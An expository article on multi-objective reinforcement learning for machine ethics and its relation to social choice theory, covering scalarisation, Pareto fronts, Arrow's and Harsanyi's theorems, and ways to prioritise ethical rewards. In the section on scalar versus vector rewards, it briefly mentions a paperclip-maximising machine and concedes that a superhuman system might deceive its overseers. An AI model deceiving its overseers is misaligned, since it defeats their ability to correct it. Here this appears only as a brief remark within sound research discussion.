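# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for ethical decision-making and its relation to computational social choice

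## What are multi-objective reinforcement learning and computational social choice?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from several reward signals, one for each objective. Computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science, studies procedures for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and how much computation those procedures need. The two fields have separate origins and largely separate literatures, but in both, someone has to pick a rule for making a choice when several evaluations of the same options conflict. In ethical applications of MORL, the rewards stand for moral values, moral theories or the interests of different people, so picking the rule is partly a moral choice.

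### From one reward to several

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent that acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The standard model, a Markov decision process (MDP), lists the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each such transition, and a distribution over starting states. The agent's rule for acting is its policy. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation; a stochastic policy gives probabilities. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task), often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

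return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes. A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance, so it tries actions, estimates the returns that follow, and shifts its policy towards the actions with higher estimated returns.

With a single reward, this problem has a convenient structure. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes that structure and then shows how much of it is lost with several rewards. Because the return is a sum, the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Most standard algorithms rely on this recursion, called the Bellman equation. In the usual discounted setting, there is also always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on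 the current state, so an agent with one reward gains nothing by choosing actions at random or remembering how it reached that state.

Most real tasks have more than one aim, and designers commonly combine the aims into one number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) describes a reservoir with a hydro-electric plant. The engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a bonus for power and a penalty for every time step of unmet irrigation demand. The engineer then trains the controller and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. Doubling the bonus for power does not necessarily double the power produced. The engineer is also guessing at a trade-off that the government, or whoever else is responsible for the reservoir, should decide.

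A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is an MDP whose reward is a vector with one number per objective. Returns are vectors too, and each policy has a value vector, which gives its expected return on each objective. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a speed bump, with rewards for speed, cost saving and comfort. Braking yields (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) and accelerating yields (5, −0.2, −1). Neither action scores higher on every objective, so we can't tell from the rewards alone which is better.

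A scalarisation function settles it by turning the vector into one number. The simplest kind, a linear function, multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A passenger with a tight budget, a bad back and no hurry might put 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on cost and 0.4 on comfort. With these weights, braking scores 1 and accelerating scores 0.

Linear weights are technically convenient because weighting the rewards at every step and then adding them gives the same total as adding first and weighting afterwards. The MOMDP therefore becomes an ordinary MDP, and every ordinary algorithm applies. Non-linear functions lack this property. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery firm with two large clients, where each delivery earns (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the firm wants to maximise the smaller of the two totals. After one delivery to each client,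 the totals are (1, 1) and the smaller is 1. If each delivery is scored separately, the smaller component is 0 both times, and the scores add up to 0. The Bellman equation no longer holds for the scalarised score, and the best action can depend on the rewards already collected. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with the same minimum rule and an agent that must choose between a reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish on (7, 7). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish on (5, 5), since the other choice would leave it with (9, 4).

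Some policies can be compared without a scalarisation function. One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, which contains the best policy under any scalarisation function that increases whenever a component increases. A convex coverage set can be smaller, because it only needs to contain a best policy for each choice of linear weights.

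### Three policies

The gap between the Pareto front and the convex coverage set is easiest to see in a small example. An agent has one ten-hour day to spend on two clients who live far apart, and only three plans are open to it. Policy A gives the whole day to the first client, and policy C gives it to the second. Policy B divides the day and loses two hours on the road. The value vectors are

A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (0, 10).

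The two numbers could just as well measure two moral values, or the verdicts of two moral theories.

Neither A nor C dominates B, because each of them scores 0 on one component where B scores 4. All three are therefore on the Pareto front of the deterministic policies. With a weight w on the first component and 1 − w on the second, A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w), and B always scores 4. The larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is never below 5, so B never wins. The convex coverage set is therefore just A and C, and no choice of linear weights will make the agent divide its day. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a mine owner prefers a site with a little of two minerals over richer sites with only one, so as to appease clients with different interests. That preference implies a non-linear scalarisation function, such as the minimum, which gives B a score of 4 and A and C a score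 of 0.

An agent that flips a fair coin between A and C has the value vector (5, 5), which dominates B. Any lottery that picks A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 also dominates B. Roijers and colleagues call such a lottery a mixture policy, and they prove that in discounted problems, mixtures of policies from the convex coverage set are enough to match or beat every policy. The full Pareto front is therefore necessary only where the scalarisation function may be non-linear and randomising is not allowed. Some ethical decisions meet both conditions. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a patient's treatment, which a doctor should perhaps not choose at random. The clients might also object that no single day ends at (5, 5). This matters if one scores each episode separately (expected scalarised returns, ESR) rather than the average over episodes (scalarised expected returns, SER).

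B's place on the front also depends on the choice being made only once. If the choice recurs every day and the whole run counts as one episode, a deterministic agent can alternate between A and C. With a discount factor γ per day, alternating is worth 10/(1 − γ²) to the first client and 10γ/(1 − γ²) to the second, while always choosing B is worth 4/(1 − γ) to each. Alternating therefore dominates once γ exceeds 2/3. Roijers and colleagues trace the point to a 1982 example by White with the rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The example here therefore needs the stipulation that A, B and C are the only deterministic policies.

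### When one policy is enough

Whether an algorithm should return one policy or many depends on when someone can state the weights. If the weights are fixed before training, one policy is enough. The problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning if the objectives are combined linearly, but combining them with a non-linear function requires special methods.

Often the weights are not known until after planning. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that trades travel time against pollution, where the operator must buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Computing a new plan each morning may be infeasible, so the operator computes a set of policies once, including a best policy for every possible price, and looks up the right one when the day's price is known. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who usually balances cost, time and comfort in one way but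 needs a different balance on the day of an important meeting.

In other cases nobody can state the weights. If a faster railway line would spoil a beautiful view, the designer may be unable to put a number on the lost beauty, and members of a committee or legislature may propose conflicting numbers. Roijers and colleagues call this the decision support scenario. The algorithm discards policies that are not optimal under any admissible scalarisation function, and people choose among the rest. The argument for this approach, which comes from decision analysis, is that people find it much easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs in advance.

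Finding a set of policies takes more computation than finding a single policy. One early method, the convex hull value iteration of Barrett and Narayanan, stores a set of value vectors for every state and action where an ordinary algorithm stores one number. According to Deschamps and colleagues, many newer methods give a neural network the weights as an extra input and train it on randomly drawn weights, so that one network covers them all. These methods recover convex coverage sets and cannot find a policy like B, although some of the papers describe their output as Pareto sets.

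### Voting rules

In social choice theory, each individual ranks a set of alternatives from best to worst. The list of everyone's rankings is called a profile, and a voting rule turns a profile into a collective choice. The subject goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and responds positively to a change of vote. Choosing a rule is harder when there are three or more alternatives.

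Plurality elects the alternative that most voters put first. With m alternatives, the Borda count gives an alternative m − 1 points for each voter who ranks it first, m − 2 for each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0, and elects the alternative with the highest total. Condorcet's method compares alternatives in pairs by majority vote, and an alternative that beats or ties every other is a Condorcet winner. The encyclopedia gives an example in which these rules produce different winners. Out of 100 voters, 34 rank the alternatives x, y, z from best to worst, 33 rank them y, z, x, and 33 rank them z, y, x. Plurality elects x with 34 votes, although 66 voters put x last. In pairwise contests, y beats x by 66 to 34 and z by 67 to 33. Borda also elects y, with 133 points to 99 for z and 68 for x.

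A Condorcet winner need not exist. Take three voters:

- voter 1 ranks x above y above z
- voter 2 ranks y above z above x
- voter 3 ranks z above x above y

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, even though each voter's preferences are consistent. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative.

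The Borda count always produces a ranking, but voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with four candidates. One voter ranks them p, q, r, s and two others rank them q, p, r, s, so q beats p by 8 points to 7. If the first voter falsely ranks q last, q drops to 6 points and p, that voter's favorite, wins. Borda is said to have answered that his scheme was meant for honest people. Nearly every voting rule has this weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule which accepts all rankings, always names a single winner and can elect at least three alternatives is either a dictatorship or open to this kind of manipulation.

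Computation entered the subject partly through the study of manipulation. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that under some voting rules, working out how to lie successfully is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Manipulation is then possible in principle but impractical. Researchers in computational social choice also study how long it takes to find the winner when voters are honest, and what happens when there are too many alternatives to list. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that this happens with policies, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so nobody could rank them all on a ballot.

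### Arrow's theorem, and what rankings leave out

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some cleverer rule might avoid all these defects. He looked for a procedure that takes in a profile of rankings and puts out a collective ranking, and he imposed five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure accepts every logically possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the collective ranking is always complete and transitive. It compares every pair, and if it puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, it puts x at least as high as z.
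- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with at least two individuals and three alternatives, no procedure meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only the ordering condition, as the cycle shows. The Borda count fails independence. In the four-candidate election, the collective ranking of p and q flipped even though no voter changed their mind about the two. Restricting the domain can prevent majority cycles. With an odd number of voters, no cycles occur if all voters see the alternatives along the same line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an alternative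 less the further it lies from their favourite.

The other way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to supply more information. Arrow's inputs are ordinal, so they record the order in which each person ranks the alternatives but not how strongly anyone feels. In the example of the ten-hour day, the first client ranks A, B, C and the second ranks C, B, A. Those rankings would be the same if B were worth (9, 9) or (1, 1). The Borda count gives every policy two points in all of these cases, and no rule that uses only rankings could treat the cases differently. Cardinal utilities also record the size of the differences, which seems to be the missing information.

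Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it is not enough. If each person's utilities sit on a private scale, with its own unit and its own zero, the impossibility comes straight back. What lifts it is interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one can measure one person's utility on the same scale as another's, at least in part. When cardinal welfare functions escape Arrow's theorem, they do so by relaxing his assumption that inputs are ordinal and incomparable between persons, and the work is done by the second half. Different rules need different kinds of comparison, as changes to the first client's scale bring out:

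| First client's scale | Value vectors | Highest sum | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (0, 10) | A and C tie | B |
| Multiplied by 3 | A (30, 0), B (12, 4), C (0, 10) | A | B |
| Raised by 10 | A (20, 0), B (14, 4), C (10, 10) | A and C tie | C |

Adding utilities, as utilitarians do, makes sense only if a gain of one unit means the same for both clients; where each scale starts is irrelevant. Ranking policies by the worse-off client requires that levels be comparable, so a shift of the starting point changes the answer. (Tripling leaves the minimum's choice alone here only because A and C each contain a zero.)

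Choosing weights in MORL involves the same assumption. If two reward components have equal weights, tripling the first has the same effect as changing the weights to 3/4 and 1/4, so whoever sets the weights also sets an exchange rate between the scales. Alamdari and colleagues point out that this creates a problem for agents that learn what people want by watching them. Doubling someone's reward function doesn't change that person's best policy, so an agent cannot infer the scale from behaviour, but the doubling can change which policy maximises the sum over people. The researchers prefer rules that do not depend on the scale. Philosophers still dispute how much comparison a group decision requires. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Journal of Philosophy, 2023) examines the old claim that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons of welfare, and finds it refuted on a narrow reading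 but supported on a broader one.

### One vector, three readings

A scalarisation function is formally the same object as a social welfare function, since the first maps a vector of returns to a number and the second maps a vector of individual utilities to a number. The policies correspond to the alternatives, the components of the value vector to the individuals, and the scalarisation function to the aggregation rule. Recent papers use this correspondence explicitly. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a welfare function aggregates the utilities of "all users (or objectives)", and *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses the social welfare function from social choice theory to combine the objectives of a language model. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) scores policies with a family of welfare functions that ranges from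 the plain average to the minimum.

Social choice can also help after training, when there is a set of policies but nobody has specified weights for the objectives. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) treats narrowing a Pareto front to a handful of options as a multi-winner election, like voting for a committee.

There are three main interpretations of what the components represent. They may represent moral values. Deschamps and colleagues suggest that each component could encode a virtue, in which case the weights express a value system, meaning the relative importance of each value. The components may instead represent moral theories. Each component then measures how well a policy does according to one theory, and its weight is the credence, or degree of belief, that the theory is correct. Finally, the components may represent people. Alamdari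 and colleagues define a MOMDP in which each reward function belongs to a different individual, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes work that treats each group of annotators, the people who compare a system's outputs for training, as a separate objective.

The same mathematics applies under either reading, but the arguments for particular rules depend on which one is meant. For example, Arrow's unrestricted domain condition requires a voting rule to handle every possible combination of preferences, which makes sense for people because they might want anything. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in the 1980s that the condition has no place when the "voters" are values, because a moral criterion can rank a given set of alternatives in only one way. Her objection seems right, though related impossibility theorems do exist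 for a single fixed profile, with a different condition in place of independence. A designer who wants one scalarisation function for many environments will also meet many patterns of conflict between the same values. This resembles Arrow's problem, except that Arrow holds the alternatives fixed.

The difficulties with comparability also apply to values. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a survey chapter on machine ethics, cites a view popular in ecology that there is no common measure, monetary or otherwise, by which a gain could make up for a loss in a given value. The non-dictatorship condition, however, hardly carries over to objectives. Arrow's dictator is an individual whose strict preferences always win, so that everyone else's preferences only break ties. This is intolerable among citizens, but among objectives it amounts to a strict priority, which a designer may well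 want safety to have over speed. There is also no presumption that objectives deserve equal weight, as citizens' votes do.

Strategic voting also isn't a concern when the objectives represent values or moral theories. Reward components are calculated rather than reported by voters with a stake in the result, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has no practical relevance. It becomes relevant when the numbers come from people who know how the system will use them, because they could give false numbers to influence the result.

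Persons also differ from values in having rights. Sen concluded that even minimal respect for personal rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. In his best-known example, Lewd and Prude are two people with one scandalous book. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd. If each has the final say over his own reading, Lewd reading ranks above nobody reading, and nobody reading ranks above Prude reading. But both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so the Pareto principle completes a cycle. A scalarisation function over persons cannot represent such a right, because it gives two policies with the same value vector the same score, however they produced it. Protecting a person's right to choose therefore requires something else, such as a constraint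 on the policies themselves.

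## Why use several rewards for ethics, and what does the field cover?

An agent with several rewards still has to choose one action at a time, so it usually combines its rewards into a single number with a scalarisation function. A designer could therefore write a single reward that already includes the ethics. Whether that works depends partly on mathematics and partly on what designers can know before they train the agent.

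### The argument for a vector

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) start from the need to constrain capable AI systems so that their behaviour stays beneficial. Ethicists, lawyers and safety researchers have proposed very different frameworks for these constraints, but all of them require the agent to consider several factors that can conflict. The researchers show that utility functions can represent these frameworks, but argue that the usual approach of giving each outcome one number and maximising its expected value does not support such decisions well enough. They propose keeping the utilities as a vector and choosing actions with a non-linear rule. One component can then be the output of a set of moral rules, and another an estimate of harm.

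A single reward can depend on several factors, as the reservoir engineer's did. So the agent doesn't necessarily need several rewards just because ethics involves several factors, which is hard to deny.

*Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, by Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, gives a more practical reason. If a self-driving car hits a piece of street furniture, the penalty could be 10 points, 100 or 1,000,000, and nothing in the task favours one figure over another. Once the designer adds the penalty to the other terms, the agent can hardly tell which part of its behaviour earned which part of the reward. The paper suggests that the reward vector record only events, with a 1 if a collision happens and a 0 if it doesn't, and that a separate utility function represent how bad each event is. The number chosen for a collision is still arbitrary, but someone other than the programmer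 can now set it, and can change it without altering the record of events.

### The case for one number

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hypothesise that maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including knowledge, learning and perception. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote the relevant passages in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*. According to Silver and colleagues, one signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They also argue that a solution to the general problem will solve special cases such as multi-objective learning. In one of their examples, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation.

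Decision theory supplies a different argument. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. They assumed that its preferences are complete and transitive, and added two further conditions:

- Continuity: if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y.
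- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

They proved that such an agent behaves as if it gave every outcome a number and maximised the expected value of that number. So if an agent's ethical trade-offs are coherent in this sense, a single number for each outcome can describe them, even if nobody has written those numbers down.

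The theorem gives less support to scalar rewards than it may seem to. Its outcomes can be whole episodes, and an episode's number need not be a sum of rewards for single steps. It could be the smaller of two clients' totals, for instance. People can also reject the theorem's conditions. Someone who would accept no extra risk of death for any gain in speed violates continuity, because even a tiny chance of death makes a lottery worse than travelling slowly and safely. Someone who ranks policies by the worse-off client's expected return violates independence. In the example of the ten-hour day, this person is indifferent between policies A and C, which each serve only one client, but prefers a coin toss between them. It seems wrong to call that preference irrational, since the coin toss gives both clients a fair chance.

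### What a scalar reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out when a scalar reward can replace a vector. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, as rewards in an ordinary MDP do. Skalse and Abate take any rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on the different objectives. They then look for a single Markovian reward that ranks all policies in the same order, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. They prove that if such a reward exists, a weighted sum of the original rewards will do the job:

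R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

In finite environments, this can be shown using a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. The expected return under any Markovian reward is a linear function of this measure. A rule that depends only on value vectors must rank two policies with the same vector equally, so the replacement reward must give them the same expected return. This makes the replacement's expected return a weighted sum of the k returns in the value vector, plus a constant, because any linear function that is constant whenever k other linear functions are constant has that form.

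Most proposed ethical rules therefore have no scalar equivalent. Maximising the lowest return has one only if the same objective is lowest under every policy. Strict priority has none if two of the rewards disagree in more than a trivial way. Maximising one return subject to a minimum on another has none unless the two rewards rank policies identically, or the minimum makes no difference because all policies meet it or none can exceed it. In the ten-hour day example, the coin toss is worth the average of A and C under any scalar reward, so it cannot rank above both of them, as it does when policies are ranked by their lowest return.

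Skalse and Abate compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Suppose that each individual has a utility function, as does the group, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual expects the same utility from both. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a linear combination of the individuals' utilities. His theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and all lotteries over them. In a MOMDP there may be infinitely many histories, and only some lotteries over them correspond to a policy, so Skalse and Abate's theorem needed its own proof. Utilitarians use Harsanyi's theorem to argue for adding utilities, whereas Skalse and Abate treat theirs as a limitation of scalar rewards. Which conclusion to draw depends on whether one thinks a group should obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

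The result is also limited to cases where the scalar reward must reproduce the ranking of all policies, including bad ones. A scalar reward can always make one chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The designer can give one point for each action the policy takes and nothing for any other. For example, giving the agent a point for choosing B would make it divide its day. But this reward contains no information about the clients, and the designer has to know the right answer before training starts. Skalse and Abate defend their stricter requirement by arguing that training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

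The scalar reward must also use the same states as the original problem. If the state includes the totals earned so far, a single reward at the end of the episode can equal the smaller total. Adding these totals lets a scalar reward represent rules that score each episode separately, but it requires many more states. It does not work for rules that apply a non-linear function to averages, because those averages are still linear in the occupancy measure.

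### Describing a choice and writing it down in advance

In their reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues also argue that methods for vector rewards are more general than methods for scalar rewards, because a scalar is a vector with one component. They accept that a scalar reward may be enough for learning and imitation, but not for social intelligence or the full complexity of human language. For example, a speaker may want both to persuade a listener and to keep the listener's trust.

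Their evidence from biology is less convincing. They write that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, yet animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain avoidance. Parts of the human brain may convert these into something like a common currency, but how much each drive counts changes with context, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. However, a scalar reward can depend on the animal's state, which includes its hunger, so these changes are compatible with a single reward.

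The reply's stronger objection to scalar reward is that it may not be feasible to design one, even if some scalar reward would produce the right behaviour. One can interpret everything a squirrel does as maximising a number called "survival", but an engineer still wouldn't know how to build a reward that makes a robot behave like a squirrel. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports the claim that a single number can always describe a coherent pattern of choices, but it has no bearing on whether designers can write that number down before the agent starts work.

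Vamplew and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the second. Philosophers disagree about ethics, priorities change over time, and the engineers who build a self-driving car are rarely ethicists and may not be responsible for its use. Some situations are also unforeseen, such as a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage to products and output. They recommend a cycle of review and adjustment. The system learns a set of policies that covers all possible utility functions, a person or the system selects a policy, and an overseer reviews what happened. The overseer can then select a different policy without retraining, or add a missing objective.

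Not every multi-objective agent has these advantages. If the designer fixes linear weights before training, choosing them takes the same knowledge as designing a scalar reward, and the agent behaves the same way. The separate components then help only with diagnosis, by showing which objective the agent sacrificed for another. Changing the trade-off after training requires a set of policies, or at least a network trained on many weights. A reward vector also can't protect a value that nobody included in it. Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Additional rewards would restrain such a machine only to the extent that they cover what it might destroy, and Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers anyway.

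### What the reviews count

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) is the most systematic review of the field. Machine ethics studies how to make autonomous systems behave ethically. A search of seven databases for work published before January 4, 2024 returned 605 results, of which the review kept 62 according to its introduction, or 48 according to its methods section. The number of papers per year has risen since 2020. The review lists 13 papers under MORL, 14 under ordinary reinforcement learning, seven under inverse reinforcement learning (which infers a reward from demonstrations) and only three under constrained or safe reinforcement learning. The most common way to add ethics is to change the reward function, which 22 papers do.

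The search required "reinforcement learning" and a term such as "machine ethics", "robot ethics" or "value alignment". It would have missed most papers on fair MORL that use terms from welfare economics, so the counts understate how much work is relevant to ethical trade-offs.

Vishwanath and colleagues also sort the papers by ethical theory. They list 13 papers under the values of human experts, 12 under deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), 11 under consequentialism (which judges actions by their outcomes) and four under virtue ethics. These counts are uncertain because most of the papers do not state an ethical theory, and the reviewers generally counted a paper as consequentialist if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms. For example, one team published four papers on a "public civility game", in which an agent finds rubbish in its way and should carry it to a bin rather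 than throw it at others. The reviewers classified two of these papers as consequentialist and two as deontological.

The experiments are also hard to compare. Few teams share a test environment, and most compare their ethical agent with an agent that has no ethics, which is a weak baseline. Many papers don't specify whose ethics the agent is supposed to follow. The reviewers warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around their developers' moral intuitions.

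Deschamps and colleagues take a narrower set of methods and ask what an ethical MORL agent should be able to do. They name four desirable features, which a self-driving car can illustrate:

- It is user-centred, so it learns whether the passenger cares more about speed or cost.
- It adapts, both when a passenger has an emergency and when society starts to care about something new, such as environmental impact.
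- It follows norms, such as the local traffic rules.
- It takes account of other agents, including human drivers.

The features can conflict, for example when a passenger in a hurry wants the car to break the speed limit. Of the 13 methods in the review's table, four address two of the features and nine address only one, though the table doesn't rate how well they do so. One of the four, a method for designing environments in which several agents learn to behave ethically, combines norms with attention to other agents, but its reward vector has only two components, one for the individual's goal and one for ethics. Deschamps and colleagues also found no work on reward vectors whose length can change, which an agent would need if society added a value after training. Among other directions, they recommend extending existing techniques that enforce rules on an agent from single rewards to several.

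### The border with constrained and safe learning

Some researchers represent ethics as an additional reward, and others represent it as a constraint. A constrained agent maximises its task reward while keeping some other quantity, such as expected harm, within a limit. Mathematically, this is also a way of ranking value vectors, and Skalse and Abate include it among their multi-objective rules. Unlike an agent with an ethical reward, a constrained agent gets no credit for doing better than the limit requires, and no gain on the task can make up for exceeding it.

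Safe reinforcement learning often also requires the agent to behave acceptably while it is still learning. A reward vector alone cannot ensure this, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try harmful actions to find out that they score badly. In many of the examples that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed, such as grid worlds with forbidden squares, they struggled to find anything specifically ethical that distinguished the work from safe or constrained learning in general. They advise treating the usefulness of these techniques as established and working on how rewards and constraints can represent ethics.

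### Consequences, duties and virtues

Consequentialism is the easiest ethical theory to fit to reinforcement learning, which already evaluates a policy by the sum of its consequences. Deschamps and colleagues consider reinforcement learning a natural match for several branches of the theory. A utilitarian can give each person a component of the reward vector and add the components up. If well-being is the only good, a single reward for total well-being works just as well, so the vector is useful to consequentialists who recognise several goods or care how well-being is distributed.

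Duties are harder to represent. If a weighted sum combines a penalty for lying with the task reward, the agent will lie whenever the task reward is large enough. Giving the duty strict priority prevents this, but an agent that minimises its expected number of lies will still tell one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow, and many deontologists hold that one may not lie even then. A limit on the expected number of lies has the same flaw. Representing the duty faithfully requires a filter that removes lies from the available actions before the agent compares returns.

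For virtue ethics, Deschamps and colleagues suggest one reward component per virtue, as do Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that fixed rules fail in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides trade-offs and makes the agent likely to exploit a proxy. They understand a virtue as a stable disposition that lasts when incentives, partners or circumstances change, so they propose testing whether an agent's behaviour persists after the incentives are reversed or the partners replaced.

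By that standard, a high score on an "honesty" component is weak evidence of honesty, because the agent earned the score while honesty was being rewarded. Another method they discuss puts the virtue into the policy itself. In affinity-based reinforcement learning, the agent maximises

E[R] − λL,

where E[R] is the expected return, L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a virtuous template, and λ sets the strength of the pull. In an earlier experiment, in a role-playing environment modelled on the game *Papers, Please*, agents chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased. That was a simple setting with one agent, and someone still had to write the template.

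The objection to hidden trade-offs applies to single rewards but mostly not to MORL, which Ghasemi and Crowley recommend as part of their programme. Their point that moral objectives lack a common scale does apply to MORL. Their paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments, so it remains open whether agents trained on several rewards keep their dispositions better than agents trained on one. They also wonder whether all ethical guidance in reinforcement learning is eventually reduced to a single scalar. This happens in affinity-based learning, where the formula above produces one number.

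### When does behaviour count as moral?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what would justify calling a trained agent's behaviour moral. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies the structure that morality shares with other domains of norms, such as self-interest. Metanormative theorists distinguish overall verdicts from the considerations that contribute to them. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and come across a drowning child. Overall, you ought to save the child, but the promise still counts as a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you owe your friend an apology.

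In reinforcement learning, a policy can be right or wrong overall, and a reward can represent one consideration that contributes to that verdict. A single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason, whereas people ordinarily consider several. Knoks and Slavkovik also require the moral reward to be separate from the task reward. They criticise a well-known experiment in which Pac-Man learned not to eat ghosts. Their objection is that the reward the agent learned from demonstrations blended game points with moral penalties, so nothing in the system represented morality as such.

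They find a vector of moral rewards "much better aligned" with their analysis, but they criticise its best-known application, in which the computer scientist Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank values in a fixed order of priority. They object that the relative importance of two moral considerations can reverse between situations, which a fixed order rules out. This objection is right about strict priority, under which even a tiny gain in welfare outweighs a serious promise if welfare ranks first. It has less force against weights. Drowning reduces welfare far more than a missed dinner does, so the same weights can favour saving the child in this case and keeping a serious promise over gaining a trivial benefit in another. Some reversals are harder to capture with weights. For example, pleasure may count in favour of an action unless it is pleasure in cruelty. A designer can build this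 exception into the reward for pleasure, but that reward then contains a moral judgement that was supposed to be left to the choice of weights.

They also object that the same work treats the agent's own task as a moral value called "achievement", which can rank above other moral values but never first. Such an agent will sometimes sacrifice a moral value to complete its task. Ranking achievement last would prevent this, but the agent would then give up any amount of its task for the slightest moral gain.

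The criterion is formal, and a separate moral reward does not guarantee good morals. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early example, "Cake or Death", in which an agent does not know whether baking a cake for three people or killing them is the ethical action. Asking a companion first has the highest expected reward. But killing earns 3 points in the state where it is ethical, while baking earns only 1 in the state where baking is. Because the example has a distinct moral reward, it makes sense to call the agent's behaviour moral or immoral by that standard, even though the standard can count killing three people as right.

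## How can ethical objectives be given priority over the task?

An agent with a separate ethical reward still needs a rule for cases where ethical behaviour conflicts with its task. Many designers want ethics to take priority in those cases. They can build this priority into how the agent compares policies, or they can add the two rewards together and give the ethical reward enough weight to outweigh the task reward.

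### Three ways to put ethics first

Suppose an agent has three policies to choose from. Each value vector gives the expected return on the task first and on ethics second:

fast (10, 0), balanced (8, 4), careful (5, 6).

A lexicographic order ranks policies by ethical performance and uses task performance only to break ties, so it selects the careful policy.

A thresholded lexicographic order puts ethics first only up to a threshold θ. It ranks policies by the smaller of θ and their ethical return, and breaks ties by task performance. With θ = 4, the balanced and careful policies tie on ethics, so the balanced policy ranks higher because it does better on the task. If no policy reaches the threshold, the rule selects the most ethical one available, whereas a constrained agent with a hard limit would have no admissible policy.

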